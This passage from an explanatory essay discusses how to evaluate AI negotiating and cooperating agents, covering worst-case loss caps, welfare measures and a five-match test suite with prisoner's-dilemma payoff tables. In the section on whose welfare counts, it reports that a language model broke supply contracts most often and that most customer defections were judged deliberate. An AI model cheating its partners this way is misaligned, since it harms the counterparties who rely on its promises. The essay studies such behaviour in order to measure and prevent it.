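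The final round shows how much an agent's ranking can depend on its partners. An agent called MegaMind ranked first in the main evaluation by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. When the six finalists played each other, it came last by Elo and fourth by three voting-based methods. The winner of the final had ranked fourth in the main evaluation. MegaMind tried to pick whichever of several "personalities" would best counter its opponents, whereas the winner looked for common ground while keeping track of its own expected profit. With so few finalists, we can't tell whether this difference in design explains the result.

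Smith and colleagues note that several teams' agents did much better in the public scenarios than in the secret ones, which suggests overfitting. There were only 14 secret scenarios, and the scores of a small model from 2024 are a poor guide to what current agents can do, so the evaluation's design is now more useful than its results. However, because each agent gets a single average, a low score does not show whether partners exploited the agent or it turned down good deals.

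### Three ways to combine measures

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, which gives a training program one number to maximise, but a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. For the Trust-and-Split agents that Piche and colleagues trained, weighting payoffs in self-play and against greedy agents equally gives a score of 33.9 for agents trained with Advantage Alignment and 33.7 for those trained on summed payoffs. Yet against greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents fell only about 1 point below their security level, while the agents trained on summed payoffs fell 10 points below theirs.

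A developer can instead cap worst-case loss and maximise welfare within that limit. Powers and Shoham's safety criterion is such a cap, with ε as the permitted loss. A cap of 2 points would have excluded the summed-payoff agents.

The level of the cap matters a great deal. Consider again generous tit-for-tat players that make one mistake between them every hundred rounds. Over a long game, forgiving a share of defections creates a worst-case loss of the same size, so a cap of 0.05 allows an agent to forgive 5% of them. The table shows the payoff per round that the most forgiving permitted agent earns with a copy of itself:

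| Cap on worst-case loss | Payoff with a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.69 |
| 0.05 | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | 2.95 |
| 1/3 | 2.99 |

Raising the cap from zero to 0.05 gives the agents about nine tenths of what they could gain from forgiveness. A developer who sets the cap before seeing these figures might choose zero, which hardly anyone would do after seeing them.

A single score depends on a guess about an agent's partners, so evaluators should publish the whole frontier, meaning the best available result on one measure at each level of the other. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three models write strategies under selfish and public-spirited instructions, then measured welfare for every mixture of the two in groups of 4 to 256. A marketplace operator can look up the result for the share of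 selfish agents they expect, whether that is 20% or 60%.

Training still needs a single objective, and a cap on worst-case loss is the better choice because it is easy to interpret. However, testers can only estimate an agent's worst-case loss from the exploiters they have tried, so the true loss may exceed the cap. The cap may also fail to exclude any agent if a partner can ruin the outcome for both sides, so the exploiters used to enforce it should pursue their own interests.

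### Whose welfare counts?

A negotiating agent usually has a principal, the person or company it acts for. If the agent is scored on the sum of both sides' payoffs, an agent buying the part in the $20 purchase has no reason to prefer a price of $101 to $119, because the total is the same, and few companies would want to deploy such an agent.

But an agent that maximises only its principal's payoff may learn to cheat. Among the customers in Sajja and Zimmermann's supply contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its contract most often and earned the most. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customer defections as deliberate. Testing the models only against cheats would not have revealed this problem, because when a supplier defected immediately, the models withdrew their own cooperation in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. An agent can therefore be profitable and hard to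 exploit but still be an unreliable partner.

The right measure depends on who is choosing it. A company can reasonably maximise its own payoff, provided that its agent keeps its promises, does not lie and leaves the partner no worse off than without a deal. A model's developer, however, sells to both buyers and sellers. Price gains for some customers are losses for others, so its customers as a group benefit only when the agents complete more good deals. This gives developers a commercial reason to care about joint gains, though a weaker one if most partners run on a competitor's model. Marketplace operators and regulators must also consider people outside the negotiation, such as customers who pay more when sellers cooperate on prices.

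Leaving the choice to individual users could leave them all worse off. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone earning more. In larger groups, selfish instructions took over and welfare fell.

### When a strict cap is worth its price

High stakes alone do not justify a strict cap, because an average already takes the size of a loss into account. Suppose that trusting a defector in the ten-round game costs the agent *L* points instead of 1. Tit-for-tat still gains 16 points with a reciprocal partner, so it does better on average when

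*q* < 16/(16 + *L*)

The limit is 50% if *L* is 16, about 9% if *L* is 160, and about 1% if *L* is 1,600. A developer who knows *q* can compare it with the limit.

An average is misleading when the agent or its principal cannot recover from a loss. A company that goes bankrupt on its third deal never collects the gains from the next hundred. Later cooperation also can't undo the leak of a secret. Averages understate the danger when thousands of copies of an agent share a weakness, because a single exploit can work against all of them in the same week. Finally, *q* may change after release. If an agent is known to be easy to cheat, cheats will seek it out, and the share of defectors that testers measured before release will be too low.

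In these cases a developer should cap the loss that cannot be undone and leave the agent free to take small risks elsewhere. A purchasing agent might have a firm limit on advance payments and still be allowed to open with an honest offer. Capping every loss can backfire. In the collective-risk game, when the chance of catastrophe is 90%, a player who contributes 20 units while the others contribute nothing expects to end with 2 units instead of 4. Six agents with a cap of zero on expected loss would therefore contribute nothing, leaving a 90% chance of the catastrophe the cap was meant to prevent. A cap of 2 units would let them contribute.

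### A minimal evaluation

A developer can test for most of the problems described so far with five kinds of match.

1. Self-play shows whether the agent can reach joint gains at all. Testers should vary the payoffs and include cases where cooperating is pointless, as Huynh and colleagues did with a risk of zero, so that a fixed habit does not pass for good judgement.
2. Cross-play with cooperative strangers shows whether the agent's cooperation depends on a shared convention. The strangers should come from several developers and include some with a different idea of fairness.
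3. Matches against fixed defectors show how much the agent loses before it protects itself. Some defectors should alternate between cooperation and defection or turn hostile late, since an agent can withstand a constant defector and still lose to these.
4. Matches against a trained exploiter show what a determined partner could gain. The tester freezes the agent, trains a new self-interested partner against it and reports how much training that partner received.
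5. A recovery test has the partner defect once by mistake and then return to cooperation. The tester records how many rounds pass before both sides cooperate again.

Fixed defectors cannot replace the trained exploiter. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained small agents to share resources. Agents trained against an exploiter that kept learning were clearly more resistant to free riders than agents trained against a fixed opponent. A single free rider also did more damage than a group, because several free riders left less to take. Testers with a small budget can therefore start with one exploiter.

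The recovery test matters because a model that never forgives may still pass the other tests. In all 27 trials of the group games in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), GPT-4o switched permanently to defection after the first betrayal it observed, while Qwen did so in 11 of 44. These counts include trials in which a model defected before anyone betrayed it. The group also contained a hostile agent, so giving up on cooperation may have been sensible. Testing whether an agent is too unforgiving requires a partner that defects by accident and then cooperates.

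Here is what the evaluation would report for some familiar strategies over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in points per round. The stranger plays tit-for-tat, the exploiter plays a best response, and the recovery test pairs each strategy with a copy that defects by accident in the first round:

| Strategy | Self-play | With a stranger | Against a constant defector | Exploiter's gain over self-play | Average after an accident |
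|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.95 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in ten | 3 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.85 |

Only the last column separates grim trigger from tit-for-tat, and the last two rows show what forgiveness costs against defectors.

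The cross-play column adds little here because the prisoner's dilemma has only one obvious way to cooperate. An evaluation should therefore also include a game like Bach or Stravinsky, in which reasonable partners can disagree about what is fair.
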